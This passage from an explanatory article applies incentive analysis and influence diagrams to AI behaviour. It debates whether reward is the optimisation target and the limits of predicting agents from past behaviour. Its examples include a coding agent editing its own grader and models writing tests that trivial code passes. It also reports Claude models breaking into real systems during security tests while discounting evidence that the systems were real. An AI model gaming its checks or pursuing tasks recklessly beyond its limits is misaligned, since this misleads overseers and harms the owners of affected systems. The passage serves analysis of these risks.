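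Much of the incentive analysis still holds under this argument, because it does not require the system to want reward. A code-shipping system whose regret in training is below 4.1 responds to the test whatever it wants, if it wants anything. If polarising users gains a recommender 20 more points of clicks, training that captures most of those points has to produce a recommender that polarises users. One of the first comments on Turner's essay makes the related point that developers typically use gradient descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward. On this reading, an incentive describes the behaviour that training favours, and a theorem about optimal policies describes the behaviour that would result if training pushed far enough in that direction.

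The objection is stronger outside training. Suppose a coding agent could get full marks by editing the program that grades its work. If it tries this in training and the developers don't notice, the reward will reinforce the behavior. If it never tries, it can look optimal in training even though it would have a large regret in a diagram that includes the edit. Whether it would edit the grader after training then depends on what it learned to pursue, which the reward function does not determine.

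Evidence that models game their objectives is consistent with both sides of this debate. In the MONA experiments described earlier, ordinary training taught a model to write tests that trivial code could pass. The model learned to exploit a flaw in the reward, as expected from the diagram. But a model that exploits a flaw in a task need not value the score itself. Showing that it does would require testing whether it prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, which is how Turner defines a reward optimiser. Two experiments from 2026 also count against the picture of a single-minded maximiser. Zhou and Ackerman's models did not work harder for prizes they had ranked highly, and GPT-OSS-20B went out of its way for a key that earned it nothing. But neither experiment offered the model a way to cheat, so they provide little evidence about what a model does when it finds one. Marklund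 and colleagues note that most published examples of reward hacking are harmless, which fits their view that serious damage requires competence.

Turner's argument is also weaker for language models than for the robot. A language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward that is already present. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that the essay had not analysed this case. Others reject the general claim. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online in response to the essay, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern for the view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. It asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

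### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

An observer who knows a system's goal, and knows that it always does what it judges best, may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much the system's past behaviour reveals. The paper assumes that the system maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.

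Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the training data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. All of these patients recover with B and half of them with A. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients whose blood pressure is held at that level by a second drug. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure, so the system may have learned either of two models:

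| Chance of recovery with the second drug | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| According to model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| According to model 2 | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, but a system with model 1 would choose B and a system with model 2 would choose A. Across all models that fit, B's advantage over A ranges from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

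The range narrows when the new environment resembles the old one. If 90% of patients in training had already had that blood pressure level, with the same recovery rates among them, B would be better by at least 35 points in every model that fits, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose A. Observing the system in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that something about the patients will change, and not how, the observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any choice.

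Richens and Everitt's observer, who sees the agent's choices under every change to the environment, could learn more than a developer, who usually sees only a few environments before deployment. Dropping the idealised assumptions widens the range further. If the system's model is slightly wrong about the training data, the range in one calculation grows to −55 to +88 points. If the system pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with at least 90% of actual recoveries, the range is no wider than −64 to +82 points. If nothing is known about how the system's goal relates to the one its developers measured, past behaviour again rules out nothing.

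### When the system's model is wrong

In a new environment, the system's own model of its surroundings may also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

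The assessment's findings can be read in terms of influence diagrams, although this reading is not Anthropic's own. In the diagram that matches what the models had been told, an attack affects only simulated machines, but the true diagram has a path from the attack to real harm. The same policy can be optimal in the first diagram and very harmful in the second, so an analyst who calculated its regret in the first would find nothing wrong.

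The models also had evidence about which diagram was true, and an optimal agent's response to such evidence depends on its utilities. Suppose an agent values a successful attack at 1 in a simulation and −99 on a real system. It should stop once it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the system is real. An agent whose utility counts only success at the task would carry on even if it were certain the system was real. The reckless behaviour in the incidents is therefore consistent with either a model that mistook a real system for a simulation or one that gave real harm too little weight. These two models would behave differently in a test where the target was clearly real.
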